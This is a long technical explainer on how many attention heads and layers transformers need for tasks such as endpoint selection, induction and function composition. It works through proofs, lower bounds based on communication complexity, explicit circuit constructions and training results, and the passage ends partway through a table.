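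Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on a function that adds up four maximums. They trained one-layer models with one to five heads on sequences of 8 to 128 tokens. With fewer than four heads, the error grew with the length of the sequence. With four, it dropped sharply and became similar across lengths. The pattern was similar when they held the total width at about 32, so the improvement seems to come from the extra heads and not just from extra width.

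Comparable transitions appeared on real data, at about 12 heads per layer in a two-layer model that picked the right passage for a search query, and at about 10 in a four-layer image classifier. This evidence is weaker because D is unknown for these tasks, so there was no predicted number of heads to check. Each additional head also widened the model, by 32 dimensions in the search task and 16 in the image task, so either change could have caused the improvement.

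## Choosing which of two tokens to copy

In the endpoint selection task, a layer must copy one of two tokens, and a third token determines which. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues introduced the task in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (2026) and proved that a single head cannot solve it in general, whatever its width and precision. The input is u, v, i, #, where u and v are the candidates, i is the selector and # is the fixed query token. The correct output is u if i is 1 and v if i is 2. The layer is attention-only and has a linear readout.

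A head can attend to the first position or to the second, but the query always comes from #, so the selector cannot change the two candidates' scores. It can only reduce both attention weights by the same proportion and add its own value vector to the output.

### Both orders of the same pair

The smallest impossible case has two tokens, a and b, which may appear in either order. The logit of a minus the logit of b is a sum over the input tokens, divided by the softmax denominator. Each token contributes its exponentiated score times the amount its value raises a's logit above b's. As in the parity proof, we can ignore the denominator because it is always positive and doesn't affect the sign of the difference.

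Let P be the combined contribution of a, b and # when a comes first, and let R be their combined contribution when b comes first. Let s₁ and s₂ be the contributions of the two selectors.

| Input | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, 1, # | a | P + s₁ > 0 |
| a, b, 2, # | b | P + s₂ < 0 |
| b, a, 1, # | b | R + s₁ < 0 |
| b, a, 2, # | a | R + s₂ > 0 |

Adding the first and last requirements gives P + R + s₁ + s₂ > 0, but adding the other two gives P + R + s₁ + s₂ < 0. The same sum can't be both positive and negative, so no weights can meet all four requirements. This is XOR again, with the order of the candidates as one bit and the selector as the other.

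### Which pairs one head can handle

Some tasks allow only certain input pairs. Tesfaye and colleagues treat each allowed pair (u, v) as an arrow from u to v in a directed graph. If both (a, b) and (b, a) are allowed, the graph has a cycle of length two. They prove that one head fails on every graph that contains a cycle of any length. Their proof merges neighbouring arrows until only two are left, but a more direct argument also exists.

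For each token t, let h(t) be selector 1's contribution to the logit of t minus selector 2's, again before the division. For any arrow from u to v, changing the selector from 1 to 2 must change the answer from u to v. The contributions of u, v and # stay the same, so this requires h(u) > h(v). Arrows from a to b, b to c and c to a would therefore require h(a) > h(b) > h(c) > h(a), which is impossible.

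If the graph has no cycle, the tokens can be ranked so that every arrow points from a lower rank to a higher one. The selector can then use rank instead of position. For example, if every input lists two days of the week in calendar order, selecting the second day is the same as selecting the one later in the week.

Tesfaye and colleagues build a head that uses such a ranking. In a simplified version, the first candidate adds 1.1 to its own logit and the second adds 1. Selector 1 has a very low score, so it contributes almost nothing and the first candidate wins. Selector 2 adds a bonus that grows with rank, for example 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. On the input A, C, 2, #, the logits are 1.3 for A and 1.6 for C, so C wins. On B, C, 2, #, they are 1.5 for B and 1.6 for C, so C wins again. The full construction handles n tokens with a width of n + 1.

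### The best possible error

The same head makes only some errors on a graph with cycles. With selector 1 it is right on every arrow, and with selector 2 it is right on every arrow that goes up the ranking. But if the input is C, A, 2, #, then C gets a logit of 1.7 and A gets 1.2, so the head wrongly outputs C.

Let m be the number of arrows (not the width, as elsewhere), and let |MAS| be the number of arrows in the largest acyclic subgraph, which is the largest set of arrows that contains no cycle. If the ranking follows this set, the head is wrong on m − |MAS| of the 2m inputs. When all inputs are equally common, its error rate is

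(m − |MAS|) / (2m) = 1/2 − |MAS| / (2m)

No single head can do better. If a head gets both selectors right on an arrow from u to v, then h(u) > h(v), so the arrows it handles perfectly cannot form a cycle. There are therefore at most |MAS| such arrows, and the head makes at least one error on each of the others. The best head can still be hard to find, because finding the largest acyclic subgraph is hard in general.

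If all ordered pairs of n tokens are allowed, there are m = n(n − 1) arrows, which come in opposite pairs. An acyclic subgraph can contain at most one arrow from each pair, and any ranking of the tokens keeps exactly one. So |MAS| = m/2, and the best possible accuracy is 75% for any number of tokens. Always copying the first candidate would give 50%.

The best head makes far fewer errors on other graphs. In a single cycle of eight tokens, removing one arrow breaks the cycle, so the best head is wrong on one input in 16. In a single cycle of a million tokens, it is wrong on one input in two million. One head cannot solve the task exactly on either graph, and its error rate depends on what share of the arrows must be removed before the tokens can be ranked consistently.

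### How two heads solve it

Two heads are enough for every graph. In the construction of Tesfaye and colleagues, each candidate has its own dimension and copies itself. Head 1 gives the first position a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, and head 2 does the reverse. Each selector has a very low score in the head with the same number and a score of 0 in the other head. It affects the candidates' logits only by taking attention weight from them in the other head. The table shows the weights when the selector is 2.

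| Token | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.475 | 0.212 | 0.687 |
| Second candidate | 0.175 | 0.576 | 0.751 |
| Selector | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| # | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.387 |

The second candidate wins by 0.751 to 0.687. With selector 1, the two heads swap roles and the first candidate wins. The margin does not depend on the number of tokens, so constant precision is enough, but the width is n + 3.

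Tesfaye and colleagues also give a width-five version, in which the tokens lie on a circle. Their proof uses the same attention weights, and the construction fails with those weights because a nearly equal blend of two points on a circle lies in a direction between them. With eight tokens on the circle and candidates at 0° and 90°, the candidates' logits would be 0.69 and 0.75, but the token at 45° would get 1.02.

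The result still holds if the selector almost completely switches off the wrong head. Selector 2 can score much higher than either candidate in head 1 and much lower than both in head 2. Head 1 then adds almost nothing to the logits, and head 2 outputs almost exactly the second candidate. The weight left on the wrong candidate has to shrink like 1/n, because neighbouring points on the circle move closer together as n grows. The scores therefore grow with log n, and a number of bits proportional to log n is enough, as Tesfaye and colleagues state.

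Rajaraman and colleagues extend the task to k selector bits, whose parity determines which candidate to copy. This takes exactly k + 1 heads, since the order of the candidates acts as one more bit. In their solution, the selector bits change the size of each head's contribution to the first candidate's lead over the second. With one selector bit c, head 1 could contribute 0.5/(c + 1) and head 2 could contribute −0.9/(c + 2). The total is 0.05 when c is 0 and −0.05 when c is 1, so the model copies the first candidate in the first case and the second candidate in the other.

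### What training finds

Tesfaye and colleagues trained one-layer attention-only models of unrestricted width on several graphs. They measured accuracy on the training sequences, so the experiments test whether training can fit the task, not whether the trained models generalise. The table compares their best one-head models with the limit from the error formula.

| Graph | Inputs | Most that one head can get right | Best trained model |
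|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 8 tokens | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 14 tokens, cycles broken by removing one arrow | 34 | 33 | 32 |
| 22 tokens, cycles broken by removing two arrows | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| 8 tokens, all arrows | 112 | 84 | 81 |

On graphs of different sizes with all arrows present, the best one-head accuracies were 64.55%, 68.5%, 70.83% and 72.40%. Each is the best of more than 30 runs, or more than 50 for the two middle graphs. Accuracy stayed below 75% even when the width was much larger than the number of tokens. One head cannot represent a solution that exceeds 75%, but weights that reach 75% exist, so the remaining shortfall comes from training.

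Two-head models reached 100% accuracy on graphs containing every arrow among up to 128 tokens. The width they needed seemed to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, although a constant width is enough in theory. On acyclic graphs of up to 128 tokens, one-head models were more than 98% accurate at widths of 16 or less, so the construction's width of n + 1 is probably much larger than necessary.

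The trained models kept residual connections and layer normalisation, which the proof leaves out. The residual connection adds the vector of # to the head's output, and this vector is the same for every input. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that in their model of XOR, the readout threshold can absorb this constant. The proof for endpoint selection also still holds, because adding a constant to the logit difference is the same as adding it to every token's value. Layer normalisation before the head only changes the token vectors. After the head, it divides all the logits by the same positive number, so the proof could fail only if a learned constant is added after that division.

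### Finding the name that appears once

A similar experiment shows why a failure in training is weaker evidence than a proof. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gave models two different names, then one of them again, then a fixed query token. The model had to output the name that appeared only once, so the answer after "John Mary John" is "Mary". With six names there are 60 possible inputs. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads, each half the size, it was always right.

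The four inequalities do not apply to this task, and a single head can represent it if each combination of name and position has its own vector. The head gives the three names equal weight. The first two raise their own logits by 1 and the third lowers its own by 1, so the name that appears once ends with a logit of 1 and the repeated name with 0. Adhikari concludes instead that a single head cannot both identify the right name and copy it.

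Adhikari's models used additive position embeddings, which rule out this solution because a name's part of the value vector is the same in every position. A less obvious solution still exists at sufficient width. Each name gets a different attention score, so the weight on the third position shows which name is there. A quadratic bias, like the one that lets a head copy any vocabulary with one dimension, then lowers that name's logit relative to the others. The experiment is therefore evidence about which solutions training finds.

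### Lookups in several steps

Endpoint selection is a special case of 2-hop induction. Tesfaye and colleagues turn the input a, b, i, # into the string

1 a 2 b # i #

The final token, #, also appears earlier in the sequence, followed by i, so the first lookup returns i. If i is 1, the second lookup finds the 1 at the start and returns a, and if i is 2, it returns b. Only a, b and i vary between inputs, and the query token is always #, so the same four inequalities rule out a solution. One head with a linear readout therefore cannot perform 2-hop induction at any width or precision.

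A single head also fails at ordinary induction. The strings below follow a pattern that Sanford and colleagues use in their proof about the size of one-layer models. The task is to output the token that followed the earlier question mark.

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| ? 0 0 1 ? | 0 |
| 0 0 ? 1 ? | 1 |
| ? 1 0 0 ? | 1 |
| 0 1 ? 0 ? | 0 |

The first and third tokens depend only on where the earlier question mark is, and the second and fourth depend only on the order of the two possible answers. Changing either that position or that order reverses the correct output, so the four requirements contradict each other as before. Even 1-hop induction therefore needs at least two heads in this kind of layer.

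For longer chains, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that k heads cannot perform (k + 1)-hop induction. They write a parity problem as a string that the lookups solve one bit at a time. With three bits, one such string is

a 1 b 0 0 a 1 b ? 1 ?

The first lookup starts at the final question mark and returns 1. The most recent earlier 1 is followed by b, and the most recent b before that is followed by 0, so the 3-hop answer is 0. One bit sets the order of the 1 and 0 in the first four tokens, another sets the order of the a and b in the next four, and the third sets the digit after the earlier question mark. Changing any one of these bits reverses the answer, and no token depends on more than one of them. By the alternating-sum argument, the layer needs at least three heads.

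The position of the earlier question mark can supply one more bit, which improves the bound by one. In the string

a 0 b 1 ? a c b ?

the 2-hop answer is 0. Swapping the 0 and the 1 changes it to 1. So does swapping the second a with the second b, or the first question mark with the c. These are three independent bits, so even two heads cannot perform 2-hop induction. Each further hop adds another bit, which means that k-hop induction needs at least k + 1 heads. The true number may be much higher. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, known one-layer solutions use a number of heads that grows exponentially with the number of hops.

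### Where the model gives its answer

As with XOR, the limit on endpoint selection depends on the fixed query token. Hsu and Xu point out that the limit disappears if the model answers at the selector, because the head can then attend to the first position when the selector is 1 and the second when it is 2. The OV circuit copies the token at that position. In a prompt such as "red, blue, second:", the colon corresponds to #, and answering at "second" would be easier for a single layer.

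Index lookup extends this easier version to many positions. The input is a sequence of N tokens followed by a number p, and the model must output the token at position p. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that one head and a small feed-forward network can do this with width and precision that grow only with log N.

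The construction gives each position a vector that is nearly perpendicular to every other position's vector. The number p has the same vector as position p. The query is p's vector multiplied by a constant η, and each key is the vector of the token's position. The score is at least 3η/4 at the right position and at most η/4 elsewhere. If η is greater than 2 log(3N), the right token gets more than three quarters of the weight. For 1,000 tokens, this threshold is about 16.

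Each token's value vector is a binary code for its identity. After averaging, every entry that should be 1 is above 3/4 and every entry that should be 0 is below 1/4, so the feed-forward network can recover the code by thresholding. The network is unnecessary if the codes use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Each entry of the average then has the right sign, and a linear readout that compares the average with every token's code gives the right token the highest logit. One attention-only head can therefore choose among thousands of positions when the query contains the choice, although it cannot choose between two when the query is always #.

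A feed-forward network can also make up for a missing head when the answer does appear at #. Tesfaye and colleagues looked for the smallest models that solve endpoint selection with all arrows present, on graphs of up to 128 tokens. One head followed by a small feed-forward network reached near-perfect accuracy with about as many parameters as two heads with no feed-forward network.

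## Why one layer cannot do induction cheaply

A small feed-forward network can replace the second head in endpoint selection, where the input has only four tokens. In induction, which has to work on texts of any length, no readout can make up for a layer that is too small. Sanford and colleagues proved that for one layer to do induction, the product of its number of heads, width and precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

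### What a first-layer key contains

In the pattern [A][B] … [A], B's key in the first layer contains no information about the token before it, so B gets the same score whether that token was A or something else. The head can easily give the earlier A a high score because the two As match, but the value vector at that position contains no information about B.

Stored rules, such as the one that completes "R" with "alph" when "Ralph" appeared earlier in the text, don't help complete a pair of names that never appeared together in training.

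*Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) removes the difficulty by changing the keys. It adds to each token's query and key a multiple of the difference between that token's vector and the previous token's vector. The score then includes the comparison induction needs, between the current token and the token before each candidate. On an associative recall task, a one-layer model with this change was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the standard version, which was no better than guessing.

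This is not yet a proof, because the earlier A also affects the head's output through its own weight and value. Information about A and B therefore reaches the readout, mixed with information about every other token. An arbitrary readout might separate it, just as one could recover a string of digits from a single number. The proof measures how much space this separation would take.

### Alice, Bob and one message

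Sanford and colleagues use a game called INDEX from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input. Alice has k bits, f₁ to fₖ. Bob has a number i between 1 and k and must determine the bit fᵢ. Alice doesn't know i, and she can send Bob only one message.

Alice's message must be at least k bits long. There are 2ᵏ possible k-bit strings, so if the message were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message. Those strings differ in at least one place, and if Bob's number points to it, he gives the same answer for both strings and is wrong for one.

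Now suppose a one-layer transformer solves induction on texts of length n = 2k + 1. Alice and Bob can use it to play the game. Together they form the string

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

Alice supplies the f's. Bob supplies the e's, with a question mark at eᵢ and a 0 everywhere else. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 2, the string is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is 0, which is Alice's second bit. The answer to the induction task is always the bit Bob needs.

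Neither player has the whole string, but they can still work out the model's output at the last question mark. A head's output is a ratio of two sums, and each term depends only on one token, its position and the query. The query always comes from "?", so Alice can calculate her tokens' share without knowing Bob's number. Let S be the sum of her tokens' exponentiated scores, and let r be the average of their value vectors, weighted by those exponentiated scores. Let T be the sum of the exponentiated scores of Bob's tokens and the final question mark, and let N be the sum of their value vectors, each multiplied by its exponentiated score. Then

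output = (S r + N) / (S + T)

For each head, Alice sends the m entries of r and the logarithm of S. Bob computes the output of every head, adds the outputs up and applies the model's output map, which gives him fᵢ. With h heads, Alice sends h(m + 1) numbers, each a constant multiple of p bits long. Her message therefore has at most C·hmp bits for some constant C, and it needs at least k, so

hmp ≥ k/C = (n − 1) / (2C)

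A larger feed-forward network after the heads doesn't help, because Bob can apply any output map. A better position encoding doesn't help either, because the embedding may be any function of a token and its position.

Replacing the softmax doesn't help either, because the argument relies only on sums with one term per token. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar bound for attention that applies any function to each score, whether or not it then divides by the total. To find a node's only child in a graph with M edges, one layer needs heads × width × precision to be at least proportional to M.

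### How long a text defeats one head

Alice has to round her numbers. The entries of r can be as large as 2ᵖ, and Sanford and colleagues keep 3p binary digits after the point so that Bob's result is accurate to within 2⁻ᵖ. Each number therefore takes roughly 4p bits.

For one head with m = 64 and p = 16, Alice sends 65 numbers of about 64 bits each, or 4,160 bits. Signs and the wider range of the logarithm bring the total to about 4,250 bits. The head must therefore fail on some text once k exceeds about 4,250, or about 8,500 tokens. This rounding keeps more digits than necessary, and keeping only 2p + 1 digits after the point would lower the limit to about 6,500 tokens. The head may also fail on much shorter texts.

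The proof uses only three symbols, so each of Alice's tokens carries one bit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries 15.6 bits, and the same head must fail at about 550 tokens.

The bound rules out induction by a full-size layer only on much longer texts. With 32 heads of dimension 128, Alice needs to send only 129 numbers per head, since r has 128 entries. At 16 bits of precision, the bound rules out induction over three symbols beyond about 540,000 tokens, and over the full vocabulary beyond about 35,000. It leaves open whether one such layer, followed by a powerful enough readout, could perform induction on shorter texts.

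### Linear in the length, not exponential

Sanford and colleagues conclude that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the induction task. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, constant width and precision proportional to log n, so their size is proportional to log n. One layer needs a size proportional to n, which is exponential in log n.

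*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) states that a one-layer, one-head model needs a hidden dimension exponentially larger than a two-layer model's. This does not mean that the width must be exponential in the length of the text, n. For one head with precision proportional to log n, the theorem requires the width to grow only like n / log n. Yang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that no single layer can perform induction if its size grows more slowly than n, so a text ten times as long requires a size ten times as large.

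The linear bound is tight up to a constant factor, because one head of fixed width can encode a string over a fixed alphabet in its output if the precision grows in proportion to n. A readout that can compute any function can then do the lookup from that output.

### A limit that no width removes

With a linear readout, one head cannot do induction, whatever its width and precision. The proof uses the four INDEX strings for k = 2 in which Alice has one 1 and one 0. Two bits specify each string. One determines which position holds the earlier question mark, and the other determines which of Alice's two positions holds the 1. Applying the alternating-sum argument of Rajaraman and colleagues to one head and these two bits gives a contradiction.

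An arbitrary readout avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to preserve averages. Suppose a head weights all five tokens equally and outputs two coordinates. The first is positive if the earlier question mark is in the first position and negative if it is in the third. The second is positive if the second position holds a 1 and negative if it holds a 0. Up to scale, the output is (1, 1) for ? 1 0 0 ? and (−1, −1) for 0 0 ? 1 ?, where the answer is 1. It is (1, −1) for ? 0 0 1 ? and (−1, 1) for 0 1 ? 0 ?, where the answer is 0. The two points for each answer are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the answers, but the product of the coordinates is positive when the answer is 1 and negative when it is 0. On longer strings, the output has to distinguish many more cases, and the INDEX bound applies.

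### Combining two facts

If a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, a model asked when Frédéric's father was born has to look up the father and then the father's birthday. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) treats such questions as the composition of two functions, a task that resembles 2-hop induction. The prompt lists the values of functions g and f, each from a set of n items to itself, and then gives an item x. The layer must output f(g(x)) at x's position.

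Their proof is a game with three players. Faye has f, Grace has g, and Xavier has to find f(g(x)). All three know x, but Faye and Grace can't talk to each other. Grace may send Xavier as much as she likes, so she tells him g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so she has to describe the whole of f. There are nⁿ possible functions, which means she needs n log₂ n bits. If a transformer layer could compose the functions, she could instead send d + 1 numbers of p bits for each of H heads, where d is the size of a head's output. The layer must therefore fail whenever

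H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

This formula allows only p bits for each number. With the more careful rounding used for induction, a head with d = 64 and p = 16 again sends about 4,250 bits, which is too few for more than about 480 items.

Peng and colleagues also bound how often the layer fails. If Faye's message is R bits too short and the functions are random, the answer is wrong with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n), provided n is large enough. For 1,000 items and a message of 4,250 bits, R is about 5,700 and the formula gives 19%. They derive this formula from a stronger inequality, which gives about 47%, so the head fails on a large share of prompts.

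Peng and colleagues point out that the function g adds almost nothing to the difficulty. Their argument also covers a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer has to appear at the last token. The query at that token doesn't contain "Einstein", so each birthplace gets the same score as it would in a question about someone else. If the model could answer at "Einstein", Faye would know which value of f to send and the proof would fail.

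A model that writes out g(x) before it answers avoids the difficulty in the same way, because its next query then comes from g(x). Longer chains still require many written steps. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) steps when the chain is long enough. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to several layers by treating each layer as one round of messages.

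### Unlimited precision

Proofs that count bits don't apply if the precision is unlimited, because a single number can then hold the entire input. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) found a limit that holds even for exact real numbers. They divide the input into two parts and look for a set of D settings of the first part for which varying the second part can produce all 2ᴰ patterns of yes and no answers. They call the largest possible D the splitting VC dimension of the task.

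For the INDEX strings, it is at least k, because the settings are Bob's k possible numbers and Alice can choose her bits to match any pattern of answers.

In a one-layer model, Alice's tokens affect the answer only through d + 1 real numbers per head, where d is now the width. If the readout is also small, the model combines these numbers in only a few arithmetic steps. A standard theorem then limits the size of any set of settings on which the model can produce every pattern of answers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues conclude that at least one of the number of heads, the width and the number of parameters in the output network must be no smaller than some fixed power of D. They apply the result to function composition, but it also covers induction, because the INDEX strings meet its conditions.

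Unlike the INDEX proof, this theorem has to account for the size of the readout, because a large enough network could decode a whole text from one exact number. The theorem doesn't specify the power, so it can't be used to calculate the length at which a given model must fail.

With a linear readout, the same idea combined with the counting method of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a bound on heads alone. Only the difference between the logits of 0 and 1 matters, so Alice's tokens affect the answer through two numbers per head, one in the numerator and one in the denominator. After we clear the denominators, the answer for each of Bob's k numbers is the sign of a polynomial in these 2h quantities, with a degree of at most h. By Warren's theorem, k such polynomials have at most (Ck/2)²ʰ combinations of signs, where C is again a constant. Alice's bits require all 2ᵏ combinations, so

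h ≥ k / (2 log₂(Ck/2))

If k is less than 2h, Warren's theorem doesn't apply, but then h is already more than k/2. An attention-only layer that performs induction therefore needs at least on the order of n / log n heads, regardless of its width or numerical precision.

### When the layout makes lookup easy

A small layer can still look up information in its input if each entry is in a convenient form. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)* (Strobl, Angluin and Frank, 2025) compares five layouts for prompts that list a function's values and end with a question about one of them. The table shows each layout for the function that sends 0 to 2, 1 to 0 and 2 to 1, followed by the question "1", whose answer is 0. Two numbers in brackets share one position.

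| Layout | Input | Small one-layer solution |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 2, 0, 1, then 1 | yes |
| Pairs in order | (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1), then 1 | yes |
| Pairs in any order | (2, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), then 1 | yes |
| Separate tokens, in order | 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, then 1 | yes |
| Separate tokens, in any order | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, then 1 | no |

"Small" means that heads × width × precision grows no faster than a power of log n, where n is the number of values. The four solutions need one head, a width of four and a precision proportional to log n. They represent each number as a point on a circle. When an argument and its value share a position, two of the four coordinates hold the argument and the other two hold the value. The head compares the question with each argument and copies the value from the matching position.

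The position vector can supply the argument when the entries are in order. For example, if arguments and values are separate tokens, the value for argument 2 is always the sixth token. The vector for that position can contain the point for 2, so the head can ignore the written arguments.

These constructions use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. Strobl and colleagues think softmax versions probably exist. The layout with values only is the index lookup task, which already has a known softmax solution.

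In the last layout, neither the value token nor its position shows which argument the value belongs to. The task is then almost the same as induction, because the model must find an earlier copy of the last token and output the token that follows it. The only difference is that a value can equal the number in the question, so the model must also distinguish arguments from values.

Strobl and colleagues adapt the INDEX proof to this layout by giving Alice the values and Bob the arguments. The question is always 0, so the query is fixed. Alice has one of nⁿ possible lists, and it follows that

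hmp ≥ (1/3) n log₂ n

A layer of about this size exists, with one softmax head and a width of 2n + 2, including a separate coordinate for each position. A token with value v gets a score of ln(v + 1), so its attention weight is proportional to v + 1. The head writes each weight into the coordinate for that token's position, so its output lists the entire input up to a common factor. A feed-forward network whose size grows as a power of n then computes the answer.

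The last layout requires softmax, because no hard-attention layer of any size can solve it when n is 4 or more. If the head attends to a single token, it misses the others. If it averages tokens with equal scores, swapping two of their values can leave the average unchanged, because each embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector.

Training results roughly followed the same division. With 100 values and eight dimensions per token, the best of five one-layer models reached at least 99.88% accuracy on each of the four easier layouts. With two dimensions per token, which is enough in theory, the highest accuracy on any of these layouts was 15.83%. When Strobl and colleagues removed the position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 1% on the two layouts that depend on them.

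On the last layout, one-layer models came close to 100% with ten values, but with 20 the best one reached only 69.8%, while the best two-layer model reached 100%. The lower bound does not explain this gap, because for 20 values it requires a size of only about 29, far below that of any model tested. Strobl and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward networks may have been too small. Training also failed where a solution clearly existed. At a width of 200, one-layer models did no better than guessing even with two values, although models with a width of 16 had solved that case perfectly.

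## What a second layer adds to an induction head

In the pattern [A][B] … [A], if a previous-token head in the first layer has copied the first A into the vector at B's position, a second-layer head can find B by matching the current A with that copy. It then outputs B.

### The circuit on one string

Yang and colleagues use the string ACABDACDCA as an example. It ends in A, and C follows the most recent earlier A, so the correct output is C. The table shows what each position contains after the first layer. A start token comes before position 1 so that the first A also has a predecessor.

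| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Copied predecessor | start | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Predecessor is A | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit matrices for such a circuit. In a slightly simplified version, each vector has three blocks (current, previous and output), each with one coordinate per vocabulary token, plus a few coordinates for the position. The embedding puts a 1 in the token's coordinate of the current block and leaves the other two blocks at zero.

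The first head scores tokens by position alone and puts nearly all its weight on the preceding one. Its OV circuit copies that token's current block into the previous block at the query position. Since a layer adds its output to the existing vector, the current block at that position is unchanged.

The second head has these matrices, where I is the identity, c is a large constant and the blocks are in the order current, previous, output:

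Q = c [I 0 0]

K = [0 I 0]

V = [I 0 0]

The second-layer head's query is the last token, and its keys are the copied predecessors. Positions 2, 4 and 7 therefore score c, and all the others score 0. The values at those positions are C, B and C, so O writes C with weight 2/3 and B with weight 1/3 into the output block, which the unembedding reads.

This head computes how often each token followed A. To return only the most recent of these tokens, Yang and colleagues add a small bonus that grows with position. With a bonus of j/20 at position j, the three matches score 1.1, 1.2 and 1.35 before multiplication by c, and no other position scores more than 0.5. If c is 40, position 7 gets 99.7% of the weight. A start token with a fixed score of 0.75 would have the highest score only when there is no match, so its value could supply the "no answer" symbol.

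The second head computes scores, weights and an average like any other head. If it were in the first layer, it would find every previous block empty and give all tokens the same score. What has changed is its input. In the second layer, the vector at position j is xⱼ + O₁V₁xⱼ₋₁, where the subscript 1 marks the first head's matrices. The part of the score that does the matching is

(Q₂ xₙ) · (K₂ O₁ V₁ xⱼ₋₁)

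Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for when the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys. The rank of the combined circuit cannot exceed the dimension of either head.

The model can't copy B into the earlier A's vector, even though the last token can already find that A, because tokens attend only backwards and B comes after A. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* that B's position therefore has to store A, even if A is useless for predicting what follows B.

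### How small the circuit can be

If each block has one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary, the width grows with the vocabulary. The constant-width solution that Sanford and colleagues cite needs only one head per layer, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than the text length n.

To get constant width, we can again place the tokens on a circle. Each block then needs two coordinates, and the position needs three, which hold 1, j and j². The first head can find the previous token with a method that Yang and colleagues describe. At position i, the query is (i − 1, 1), and the key at position j is (2j, −j²). The score is

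2(i − 1)j − j² = (i − 1)² − (j − (i − 1))²

The attention score from position i for the token at position j is highest at j = i − 1. At position 10, for example, tokens 8, 9 and 10 score 80, 81 and 80. The whole circuit fits into nine coordinates. Its margins shrink like a power of 1/n, so the scores have to grow like a power of n, and a number of bits proportional to log n is enough to store each one.

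The previous-token head depends on position information. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a construction that does induction without position encodings by using a third layer. The first layer works out each token's position, the second copies the previous token, and the third does the matching. The first layer can recover positions because a head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives the start token a weight of 1/t at position t.

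Extra layers also chain lookups efficiently. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each can perform k-hop induction at constant width, so 8 hops take five layers and 1,000 take 11. Once each position stores where its first lookup leads, a head can attend to that position and read where the next lookup leads, so each further layer doubles the number of hops. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computation, the depth cannot grow more slowly than log k unless the model becomes much larger. A one-layer model that writes out intermediate steps instead needs at least k of them, unless heads × width × precision is at least of the order of n/k⁶.

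### Two tokens in one vector

After the first layer, B's vector has to identify two tokens, B and A. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries, shared with the rest of the model, and each head can pass on only 64 numbers. One critic of the usual account argued that this leaves too little room for induction to work on every pair of tokens, and considered two possible workarounds.

In the first, B occupies part of the vector and a compressed copy of A occupies the rest. The copy of A can be rough because the second head only has to recognise it, but B needs a more accurate code because the head has to output it.

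In the second version, the previous-token head subtracts A, so the position holds B − A. The second head uses this difference as both key and value. It can still recognise A with its sign reversed, and it copies B − A to the last position. That position already holds the current token's vector, A, so the sum is B. This also requires accurate copying, or the two As will not cancel.

The critic tested a two-layer attention-only model with a width of 256 and eight heads of dimension 32 per layer. The test sequences contained a random pair AB, later another A, and random tokens around them. The critic measured induction by how much more likely B became than in a shuffled version of the same text. Induction worked for almost all tokens, but much better for some than for others. The choices of A and B mattered about equally, whereas the first account implies that B should matter more because it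 needs the more accurate code. Tokens with unembeddings close to B's also became more likely, by about half as much as B, which suggests that the head passes on an imprecise version of B.

Well-chosen codes make this less puzzling, because 16 numbers are enough to recognise a token and 64 are enough to copy it. The two codes can also share the same parts of the vector. If the first head's OV circuit turns A's code in an unrelated direction, the result typically has an overlap of about 0.04 with any given token's code in 768 dimensions, and about 0.17 with the closest of 50,000 tokens. But trained embeddings also serve other purposes and are not ideal codes, so performance is likely to be uneven across tokens.

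### Matching more than one token

In the string ACABDACDCA, C follows A more often than B does. But the last two tokens are CA, and the only earlier CA comes before a B. A head that matches two tokens therefore outputs B, while one that matches a single token favours C.

Theorists study such longer matches with Markov sequences of order k, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last k tokens. The model has to estimate these probabilities from a sequence generated by an unfamiliar process. It can find every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and count which tokens came next. For k = 1, this is the averaging version of the induction circuit.

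The table lists four ways to do this for a vocabulary of S tokens. All four use position encodings that depend on the distance between tokens.

| Construction | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Needed besides attention | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per previous token | 2 | k | nothing | (k + 2)S + k + 1 |
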